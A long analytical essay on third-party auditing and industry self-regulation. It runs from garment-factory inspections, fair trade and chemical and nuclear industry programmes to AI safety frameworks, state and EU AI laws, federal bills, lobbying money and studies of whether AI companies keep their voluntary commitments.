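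An official investigation found that the building had no fire alarms, two exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and an illegally built wooden mezzanine had helped the fire spread. Windows were barred. Survivors said managers had threatened to dismiss them unless they lied to auditors, and one former worker told Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on audit days.

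It is still unclear how the fire started. In 2020 a Pakistani court ruled that it was arson, committed because the owners had refused to pay extortion money, and sentenced two men to death. The Express Tribune's *Top court acquits two MQM workers* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court acquitted both in June 2026. Whatever started the fire, alarms and open exits would have let more people escape.

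RINA stood by its audit, blamed the government for failing to follow up inspections, and said photographs showed emergency exits and evacuation plans. An auditor can't guarantee that a door open in July will be open in September, but that is a weaker defence when alarms are missing and a floor is illegal.

Ali Enterprises had a gap between policy and practice, because SA8000 required a safe workplace and the factory was unsafe. For buyers, the problem was means-ends decoupling, because a brand could have bought from the factory and still kept a promise to buy only from inspected factories.

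Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* goes further and argues that the certificate removed any incentive for the owners or the main buyer, the German retailer KiK, to make the building safer. That would make a false certificate worse than none. This is plausible, though KiK might not have checked the building's safety more carefully without one. KiK initially paid $1 million and, after a four-year campaign, agreed to pay another $5.15 million in long-term compensation. After survivors and labour groups complained to the Italian government, RINA took part in mediation but refused to sign the settlement, according to OECD Watch. The Italian authorities then recommended a "humanitarian gesture".

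### The Accord and the Alliance

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building full of clothing factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Within months, more than 200 brands and retailers had joined one of two new inspection schemes. Both sent engineers to every factory that supplied their members, drew up a repair plan for each, and barred factories that refused to carry it out.

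| | The Accord | The Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Mostly European, such as H&M and Primark | Mostly North American, such as Walmart and Gap |
| **Who ran it** | Three brand and three union representatives, with a chair from the International Labour Organization | A board of company representatives and outsiders, with an independent chair |
| **Could unions take a company to arbitration?** | Yes | No |
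| **Repair plans complete after three years** | 2 of 1,667 | 24, or 3% of its factories |
| **Repairs made after about five years** | About 84% | 93% by its own final count, some months later |

In the three-year figures from NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Three years after Rana Plaza*, a plan counted as complete only when the factory had done everything on it, so a factory that had fixed 69 problems out of 70 was still incomplete. By that measure, both schemes look like failures, and the Accord looks worse. But by May 2017, according to WSR Network's *WSR Success Story* (2017), factories had fixed or reported fixing 77% of the hazards from the Accord's first round of inspections, although only 65 factories had finished.

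Accord inspectors found more than 122,000 hazards, roughly 70 per factory, while the ordinary audits that Short and colleagues studied recorded an average of 6.5 violations each. The counts aren't strictly comparable, since an engineer may list every faulty door separately, but they give some idea of how much a general audit of working conditions can leave out. The Accord's inspectors also ordered the temporary evacuation of 50 factories for fear they might collapse.

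The Accord was a contract between companies and unions that required the companies to disclose their suppliers and help ensure that workers were paid while a factory was closed for repairs. If a company didn't meet its obligations, the unions could take it to binding arbitration. Two global union federations brought separate cases against two brands in 2016 at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it to repair more than 150 factories. Their names were never made public. Two cases in five years isn't many, but the threat of arbitration may have moved other companies to act before anyone filed a claim.

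Critics saw the Alliance as a way for American companies to avoid that threat. Its members set their own obligations, and unions could advise them but not sue them. The companies replied that signing the Accord would expose them to lawsuits in American courts. They could also cite the Alliance's results. It finished more repair plans early on, helped factories get loans, ran a telephone helpline for workers and ended with a repair rate at least as good as the Accord's. A post on the LSE blog site credits both schemes with "robust enforcement". It's hard to see from these results what the unions' legal powers added to the work of fixing buildings.

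But many factories supplied members of both schemes, so some of the Alliance's repairs were also the Accord's, and a company-run scheme with much lower standards would have compared badly with the Accord. Companies also chose which scheme to join. Ahlquist and Mosley used customs records to identify American importers that could have joined either one, because few studies had examined why firms take part. The two repair rates therefore don't show how well a company-run scheme would do without a rival or without public attention on Bangladesh.

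Neither scheme settled who should pay for the repairs. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found that factory owners seemed unable or unwilling to bear the whole cost and that brands were reluctant to share it. Yet the factories became safer. Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* quotes a campaigner's figures of 414 deaths in factory fires between 2006 and 2009, against about 40 deaths from safety failures in the five years after Rana Plaza. In 2017, however, a boiler explosion killed 13 people at a factory that the Accord had inspected. Boilers weren't on the Accord's list either, and it added them afterwards.

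### How fair trade coffee became weaker

Even an accurate audit means less than it used to if someone has lowered the standard. Fair trade labels began in the late 1980s, when Dutch campaigners worked with Mexican coffee farmers to get them better terms. To use the label, a company had to buy from co-operatives of small farmers, pay at least a minimum price, and add a little extra for community projects.

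In *Weak Coffee* (2012), the sociologist Daniel Jaffee used interviews, documents and press coverage to study what happened when multinational companies joined fair trade. The movement had depended on small, committed companies but needed larger ones to grow. In 2000 Starbucks agreed to sell fair trade coffee after activists threatened protests outside its shops, starting with about 1% of its coffee purchases. Nestlé launched a single certified coffee in Britain in 2005 and kept selling its other products as before. Companies that bought almost no coffee on fair trade terms now used the same label as small roasters that bought all their coffee that way.

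Jaffee argues that when a movement works through labels, companies co-opt it mainly by weakening its standards. Standards can weaken without any decision, as when the fair trade minimum price for coffee hardly changed between the late 1980s and 2007 while inflation cut its value by about two-fifths. Fair Trade USA, the American certifier, made a deliberate change in 2011, when it announced that it would leave the international system and begin to certify coffee from plantations, which could supply large buyers more easily than co-operatives could. Certifiers charge a fee on each pound sold, so one large buyer can be worth more to them than dozens of small ones.

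Fair Trade USA defended the change as a way to reach more poor people. Plantation labourers are often poorer than farmers who own land, and most small farmers don't belong to a certified co-operative. A weaker standard may do more good than a strict one if it helps many more people.

Whether a looser label helps overall depends on whether the strict label keeps its buyers. Suppose a strict label raises the incomes of 100,000 farmers by $200 a year each, or $20 million in total. A looser label that brings $30 a year to 400,000 other people adds $12 million and leaves no one worse off. But if the strict label's buyers then switch to the looser one because it is cheaper and shoppers can't tell the difference, all 500,000 people get $30 each and the total falls to $15 million.

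Jaffee has good evidence of how the standards changed, but it can't show what farmers would have earned if the large companies had stayed out. Many co-operatives could sell only part of their crop on fair trade terms, so they welcomed Starbucks as a customer, even though it bought only 1% of its coffee on those terms. Certified plantations, however, were new competitors for those sales.

### Payment, sanctions, publication and control of the rules

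Companies can pay for their own inspections without choosing the inspector. The Bangladesh Accord charged brands according to how much they bought in the country, up to $500,000 a year each, and put the money into a common budget. Its chief inspector couldn't work for a brand, a factory or a union. Neither a brand nor a factory that disliked a report could turn to another auditor.

Sanctions work better when the people who can impose them have little to lose by doing so. A brand that drops a dangerous supplier has to find another one, and the supplier's workers may lose their jobs, so both have reasons to keep quiet about the danger. Under the Accord, unions could pursue the brand for the cost of repairs and keep the factory open. Both Bangladeshi schemes also applied their bans across all members, so a factory that refused one member's demands couldn't sell to another member instead.

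Results are most useful to people who can check them. The Accord published inspection reports for named factories, so workers there could check whether a promised fire door had been installed. Human Rights Watch wants auditing firms to at least disclose the limits of their audits and compare them accurately with the Accord, so that investors and regulators don't mistake a one-day audit for an engineer's inspection.

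Deciding who controls the standard is harder, because a standard has to change when people learn about new dangers, as the Accord's did after the boiler explosion. It seems safest to require that the people it protects consent to any changes. The international fair trade system voted in 2011 to give producers half the votes in its general assembly, and brands in the Accord couldn't change its terms without the unions. But control can still shift. In 2020 a new council took over the Accord's work in Bangladesh, and factory owners joined the brands and unions on its board, which gave the owners a say in the inspections of their own factories.

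## Industry self-regulation and its effect on law

The Accord let unions take a brand to arbitration, but most industry self-regulation gives outsiders no such power. Companies in the same business agree on common rules, usually through an association they pay for, and check on each other or on themselves. They often start after one company's disaster has hurt the reputation of all of them. American chemical manufacturers started their programme after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. American nuclear operators had set up a programme with far more power over its members a few years earlier, after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979.

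### Responsible Care after Bhopal

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association made it a condition of membership in 1989. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered when others were careless.

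Members accepted six codes with more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing their waste but set no amount, so a scheme to save office paper could satisfy it. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member for persistent failure, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote, a decade into the programme. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association existed largely to protect the industry from government regulation, which it could do by improving public opinion whether or not pollution fell.

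King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical firms, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Members were dirtier than other firms in the same line of business when the programme began, and they improved more slowly from 1990 to 1996. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when the analysis controlled for lasting differences between firms, but that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left in those years. The study found no sign that the programme made members better, though it doesn't establish that it made them worse. Emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that had little to do with Responsible Care.

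Companies that join a self-regulation program may differ from others in ways that also affect pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If regulators in New Jersey make Dow clean up a plant there, joining becomes cheaper because Dow already has to do part of the work. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member plant too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Comparing many such plants with similar ones owned by non-members gives a fairer estimate of the effect of membership, provided that cleaner methods don't spread between a company's plants.

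A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of reductions.

The programme probably prevented some accidents, but it's hard to say how many. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. They counted only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. The estimate was significant only at the 10% level, and before any adjustment, member plants had more accidents than other plants. When they instead matched each member plant with similar non-member plants, the estimate dropped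 to 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, use costs and benefits to explain why the same programme would help with accidents and not with pollution. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal bills, and a company can prevent many of them by getting senior managers to focus on safety. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the law didn't regulate several of the pollutants, so a company gained little by reducing them. French employers after 1968 likewise kept the concessions that paid for themselves.

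From 2005, members had to have outsiders certify how they managed safety and pollution. Berliner and Prakash cited this as a success because members began to pollute less than non-members. Two later studies don't support that conclusion. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Outside certifiers may have little to enforce when the code is vague.

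The programme did seem to help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major crisis, and less once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. This gave members some protection from each other's mistakes, even though they hadn't reduced their pollution any faster.

### Why nuclear operators listened to their inspectors

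Nuclear operators had even more to fear from each other. Some later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that by April and May of 1979, within weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, many in the industry saw that they had to help each other focus on safety. That December, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of Joseph Rees's history of the change that followed, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes their position well, because another accident at the country's worst plant could turn the public against all the others.

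INPO's inspections were much more thorough than the factory audits that clothing brands buy. By about 2010, a team of some 20 people spent two weeks at each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Many of the inspectors worked for other operators, and they wrote reports instead of filling in checklists. INPO paid its staff as well as the industry did, so it could hire people who knew as much as the managers they inspected.

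INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operators in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot to the others, whose own businesses might depend on the answer. The operators' mutual insurance company also saw the grades and charged plants with better grades less. It required its customers to belong to INPO or arrange something equivalent, and an operator that left INPO would probably have lost its cover.

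Behind this system was the NRC, which could close a plant. The case of Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests how much that power mattered. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter that the utility's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO told the company's leaders in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining. A year later it gave Peach Bottom its lowest grade, and in April 1986 Pate met the top executives privately. The insurer had already arranged to receive every evaluation. The NRC had also criticised the plant, but the problems continued.

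On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers had complained to management first. Witnesses later described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that the NRC's chairman gave the utility's executives a "tongue-lashing" that September.

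In January 1988, Pate wrote to a committee of the company's board that the situation was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He held senior managers responsible and asked the company to show the letter to its insurer and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to TMIA, a local watchdog group. The NRC (1988) also fined the company more than it had ever fined any utility before.

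INPO gave Peach Bottom its lowest grade 15 months before the shutdown, but it took whistleblowers and a regulator to close the plant. INPO helped to remove executives who had ignored its criticism, but only after the plant had closed. People in the industry took the case as proof of INPO's power. Secrecy may have made operators more candid with their inspectors, but it also meant that nobody living near the plant knew about the grade.

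INPO's members have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s. The NRC was regulating them throughout, so the decline can't be attributed to INPO alone, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, list several advantages INPO had over Responsible Care. INPO had fewer members, regulation limited the competition between them, and the NRC was the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

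### Doing just enough to prevent a law

Responsible Care may have been useful to its members even if it did little for their neighbours. In their draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study by Givel, based on the association's once-confidential documents, which argues that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. This is pre-emption by self-regulation, where voluntary action weakens or delays binding rules by reducing the demand for them. (American lawyers also use "pre-emption" for a federal law that overrides state laws, a separate matter that comes up below.)

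The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled how self-regulation can prevent legislation in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Because campaigning for a law takes time and money, companies in their model can avoid the law by improving just enough that further improvements aren't worth campaigning for.

Suppose that each tonne of pollution a factory stops emitting is worth $1 million to the people nearby and costs the company $500,000. A law would make the company cut 60 tonnes, but the residents would have to spend $25 million to get it passed. If the company does nothing, they will campaign, because they stand to gain $60 million for $25 million. Now suppose the company cuts 35 tonnes voluntarily. The law would then cut only 25 more tonnes, worth $25 million, which is what the campaign would cost, so the residents have no reason to campaign. The company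 spends $17.5 million instead of the $30 million it would have spent under the law.

The residents are no worse off. They get cleaner air worth $35 million without paying for a campaign. The law would have brought them cleaner air worth $60 million, but only after a $25 million campaign, leaving the same net benefit of $35 million. Maxwell and his colleagues showed that pre-emption can leave both sides better off once the cost of the political fight is counted. They also found that American companies reduced toxic emissions more where membership of conservation groups was growing, which suggests that companies respond to the threat of a law.

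The company can cut much less if the campaign might fail. If the campaign has a 50% chance of success, a voluntary cut of 10 tonnes is enough, because the law would add 50 tonnes and half of $50 million is again $25 million. Anything that lowers the campaign's chances, such as lobbying or donations to politicians, therefore reduces how much the company has to cut voluntarily.

The good result depends on residents being able to see that the cuts are real, and on the company maintaining them after the campaign ends, since organising a second campaign would also cost money. People who were never going to campaign, perhaps because they live further downwind or haven't been born yet, simply lose the 25 tonnes.

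Self-regulation of coal ash, a toxic waste, went badly. American power companies opposed rules on storing it and offered a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam at a Tennessee Valley Authority power plant failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. National rules followed in 2015. The voluntary plan had helped take the place of earlier rules, though it's impossible to know whether such rules would have prevented the dam failure.

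Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested pre-emption by experiment in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). They surveyed voters, environmental activists and government officials about regulation, and varied the information they gave about companies' voluntary efforts. Even fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The reaction of activists and officials is striking because they have more reason than most voters to be suspicious. But survey answers don't show how people behave in a long campaign, when opponents of the industry have time to point out what a voluntary programme leaves out.

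If the result carries over to AI, a joint pledge such as the White House accord of September 2026 should reduce demand for legislation more than a single company's safety framework does. There is little sign of this so far. After three years of voluntary commitments, voters still want AI regulation and members of Congress are still drafting it, although nobody knows how much stronger the demand would have been without those commitments.

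### When voluntary practice helps a law to pass

Voluntary action can also make a law easier to pass. Opponents often tell legislators that a proposed rule is impossible to follow or would ruin the industry, which is hard to argue when a company already follows it. Stelling and colleagues make this point about AI safety frameworks. If one company commits to outside audits, for example, others can't easily claim that such commitments are premature. The company that moved first may even want the law, so that its rivals have to bear the cost it already bears.

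California's experience fits this account. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of safety framework that several of them already had. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the existing frameworks probably made it much easier to defend.

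The same history also fits pre-emption, because the law that passed required much less than the one that failed. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to look at what a law adds to existing practice. SB 53 added fines, reports of serious incidents to the state, and protection for employees who raise concerns. A company can't withdraw any of these by editing its own policy. But the law left the most important decisions to the companies, including how much danger is too much and what to do about it.

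### How companies' own procedures become the law

Companies can keep shaping a law after it has passed. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to regulate. Her main example was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Personnel managers responded with written policies and complaints procedures, and told employers that these would protect them in court before the courts had said so.

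Once most large employers had such procedures, judges began to accept them as signs of fair treatment. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that in some harassment cases an employer could defend itself partly by showing that it had a reasonable complaints procedure and that the employee hadn't used it. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures. They deferred most when the worker had little power and when the case depended on something about the employer that a judge couldn't observe.

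A good complaints procedure helps people, so a judge can reasonably give an employer some credit for having one. This becomes unfair when the court doesn't check whether the procedure works. An employee may avoid it because the last person who complained lost their job, and a court that looks only at the policy will hold that against the employee.

Companies' own practices seem especially likely to shape the law in AI safety. Suppose a model helps someone carry out an attack and the victims sue. A judge can easily establish that the company had a safety framework, with tests and a responsible officer, but can hardly tell whether the tests could have caught the danger. The framework may then become the measure of reasonable care because no other is available. A regulator with its own engineers could investigate further, as the NRC did at nuclear plants.

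### California, New York and the European Union

Three sets of rules now rely on frameworks that the companies write themselves.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | January 2026 | January 2027 | The duties behind it began in August 2025, and fines in August 2026 |
| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Give the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each model; decide in advance which risks are acceptable |
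| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **May a company lower its own standard?** | Yes, if it publishes the new version and a justification | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but the new version must still satisfy the AI Act |

SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The framework it requires must cover models that a company uses only internally, so a company can't avoid the law by not releasing a model. The company must also publish a report when it releases a new model, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines for violations.

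New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought the bill close to California's SB 53. The final law still goes somewhat further than SB 53 because it keeps a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office to oversee developers.

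The European Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show that it complies in some other way. Under the Act, a company with worldwide sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The equivalent figure for a violation in California is $1 million, which would matter to a company of that size mainly for the embarrassment.

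All of these rules let companies revise their frameworks. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), California's law requires a company that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code requires a company to review its framework at least once a year and send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with an account of how and why the framework changed. A company that has promised to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons would break California's law by skipping a test. But it would probably comply if it instead changed the framework to require the test only for its largest models and explained that the test was slow and expensive, because the law doesn't say how good the justification must be.

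Such changes are common. Zhu traced 306 material changes to companies' existing commitments, some made before these laws took effect, and 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Some of the changes were no doubt justified, since a company that learns more about a risk may find that an old test was useless.

A law that enforces a company's own promises also gives the company a reason to promise less. A company that commits to ten tests and runs only nine breaks the law. It could have complied by committing to two and running both, though it would know far less about its model. The European rules reduce this problem because the AI Office can decide that a framework is too weak to satisfy the Act. California lists the subjects a framework must address but sets no comparable minimum level of safety.

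Companies can also choose which of their documents the law will apply to. Zhu describes Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose clause on revisions follows the California statute almost word for word. Some security audit commitments moved there from the company's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. This may have made them more binding, because the new document is written for regulators, but it also made them harder for the public to find.

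Older laws avoid the problem because they don't depend on a company's promises. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

### The bills before Congress

No federal law of this kind exists yet. Transformer, a news site about AI, describes three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

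| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan) | Provides for evaluations but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| **SAFE AI Act** (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harms to third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

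The MONITOR Act would depart furthest from the state laws, since a company would need permission and couldn't rely on having followed its own framework. The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators access that no outsider now has by right, but most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months. OpenAI supported an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act in September, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. That version would have required companies to let outside evaluators work inside them.

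Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) explained that evaluators would not have needed a licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be very hard to prove about a model nobody had used yet. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

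This looks like pre-emption by legislation, in which a company supports a mild law to head off a stricter one. The charge is plausible but hard to prove, because someone who sincerely wanted a law but doubted a strict one could pass might write much the same bill. Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that went further than the leaked bill and included a government power to block risky training. If Anthropic's revised text contains that power and leaves state laws in place, the charge will look much weaker.

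### An industry standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded organisation to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026), the organisation would be American-led, and testing could be voluntary at first and later become a condition of release in the United States. Hassabis argued that emergency restrictions the government had placed on some of Anthropic's models showed the need for more predictable procedures. Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary had helped develop a similar plan, and by September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body among themselves.

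Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers and is overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers who deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, and it can fine them or bar them from the business. An AI version with those powers would have something like INPO's force. A voluntary version would start out closer to Responsible Care, since a company that disliked its results could leave and lose little but some goodwill.

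Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, suggested in September that AI companies test each other's models. This resembles INPO's use of inspectors from other plants, but nuclear operators mostly served separate regions and had little to gain from each other's problems. An AI company that inspects a rival could learn the rival's secrets and might have a commercial reason to fail it.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone "can't change companies' behavior". Someone also has to make the company fix what the testers find. At Peach Bottom, for example, INPO found the problems years before anyone fixed them.

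### Money for and against regulation

Companies and their owners also try to influence who writes the law. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its funders were the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin say it aims to discourage politicians from regulating AI. In the pre-emption model, such spending makes a campaign for regulation less likely to succeed, so companies need to offer less voluntary action.

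By October 2026 the group and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature. Bores lost, but the winner had also endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. On the other side, Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave $3 million in October alone to a group supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Other groups that favour regulation announced several million dollars more.

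Hashim and Irwin conclude that Leading the Future misjudged an electorate that wants AI regulation. They may be right, but the group still had more than $20 million. Its failure to beat one supporter of regulation by backing another also doesn't show how its money affected less prominent candidates, or those who decided not to raise regulation at all. OpenAI's position was particularly awkward because the company supported the FRONTIER Act while its president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to a group that opposed regulation. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected.

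## What published assessments show about AI companies' commitments

Whether AI companies keep the promises they have already made is relevant to deciding whether they need a stricter law. Three research projects and a campaigning institute have published measurements that bear on this question. All four rely mostly on what the companies publish, so they provide much more evidence about the companies' documents than about what happens inside the companies.

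### Evidence on the White House promises

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the original text. The promise to guard model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company stores the weights securely, whether it has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and whether it limits access to people whose jobs require it. For each of the 16 companies, two researchers separately answered the questions from what the company had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

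The companies earned 53% of the points on average. Scores ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

The lowest average, 17%, was for guarding model weights. That figure is based on a score of zero for Palantir, a data-analysis company, but elsewhere the same paper gives Palantir full marks and puts the average at 23%. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published no adequate evidence on any of the three questions.

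A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, so the company may have broken its promise or may have kept it without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well and not describe its security because the details would help a thief. Silence is harder to excuse on the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, since people won't respond to a reward they haven't heard of. Eight companies scored zero on that promise too, and the average score was 34%.

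Some of the high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but Wang and colleagues gave full points to the half that made no models producing sound or images. The other half averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but this reporting also helps to sell the models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

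The scores can't show whether the commitments changed anything, either. Wang and colleagues didn't score what the companies were doing before July 2023, so a company could have earned many of its points for things it was already doing.

### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI examined what a company would be doing if it followed its safety framework in full. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who is in charge. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than loose wording such as "we may consider".

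The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. For example, G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has a risk committee of senior managers, OpenAI has a standing safety advisory group, Anthropic has an executive responsible for its policy, and Nvidia promises regular safety drills. Most companies could therefore promise much more by copying what their peers already do or promise.

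But 54% is still far below the maximum score, because on some criteria there is hardly any good practice to copy. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk the company would accept. No company promised to let outside testers write up their findings without interference.

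The standard is deliberately demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, so a score of 34% isn't comparable to 34% on a school exam. The gaps between companies, and between most companies and the best practice, are more informative than the absolute scores.

Each score also applies to a particular version of a framework. Anthropic's is for version 2.2, from May 2025, which still contained a pause commitment. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues scored the new versions, from August and September 2025. Since then, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have issued newer versions, so half of the scores apply to versions the companies have replaced.

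SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they were generous to G42. Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out, which may explain G42's result more simply than generous scoring would.

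The main limit of scoring promises is that a company that wrote a strict framework and ignored it would score higher than one that tested its models carefully but wrote little down. The method also doesn't measure the quality of a test, so a company gets credit for setting a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

### What readers learn when a framework changes

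Stelling and colleagues found that several promises became vaguer when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version, the company said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. Unless a company lists its changes and explains them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learnt something or is backing away from a promise.

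Zhu measured how often companies tell readers what they have changed in their commitments. The study compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. It counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firm the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Zhu then looked for each material change in the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post.

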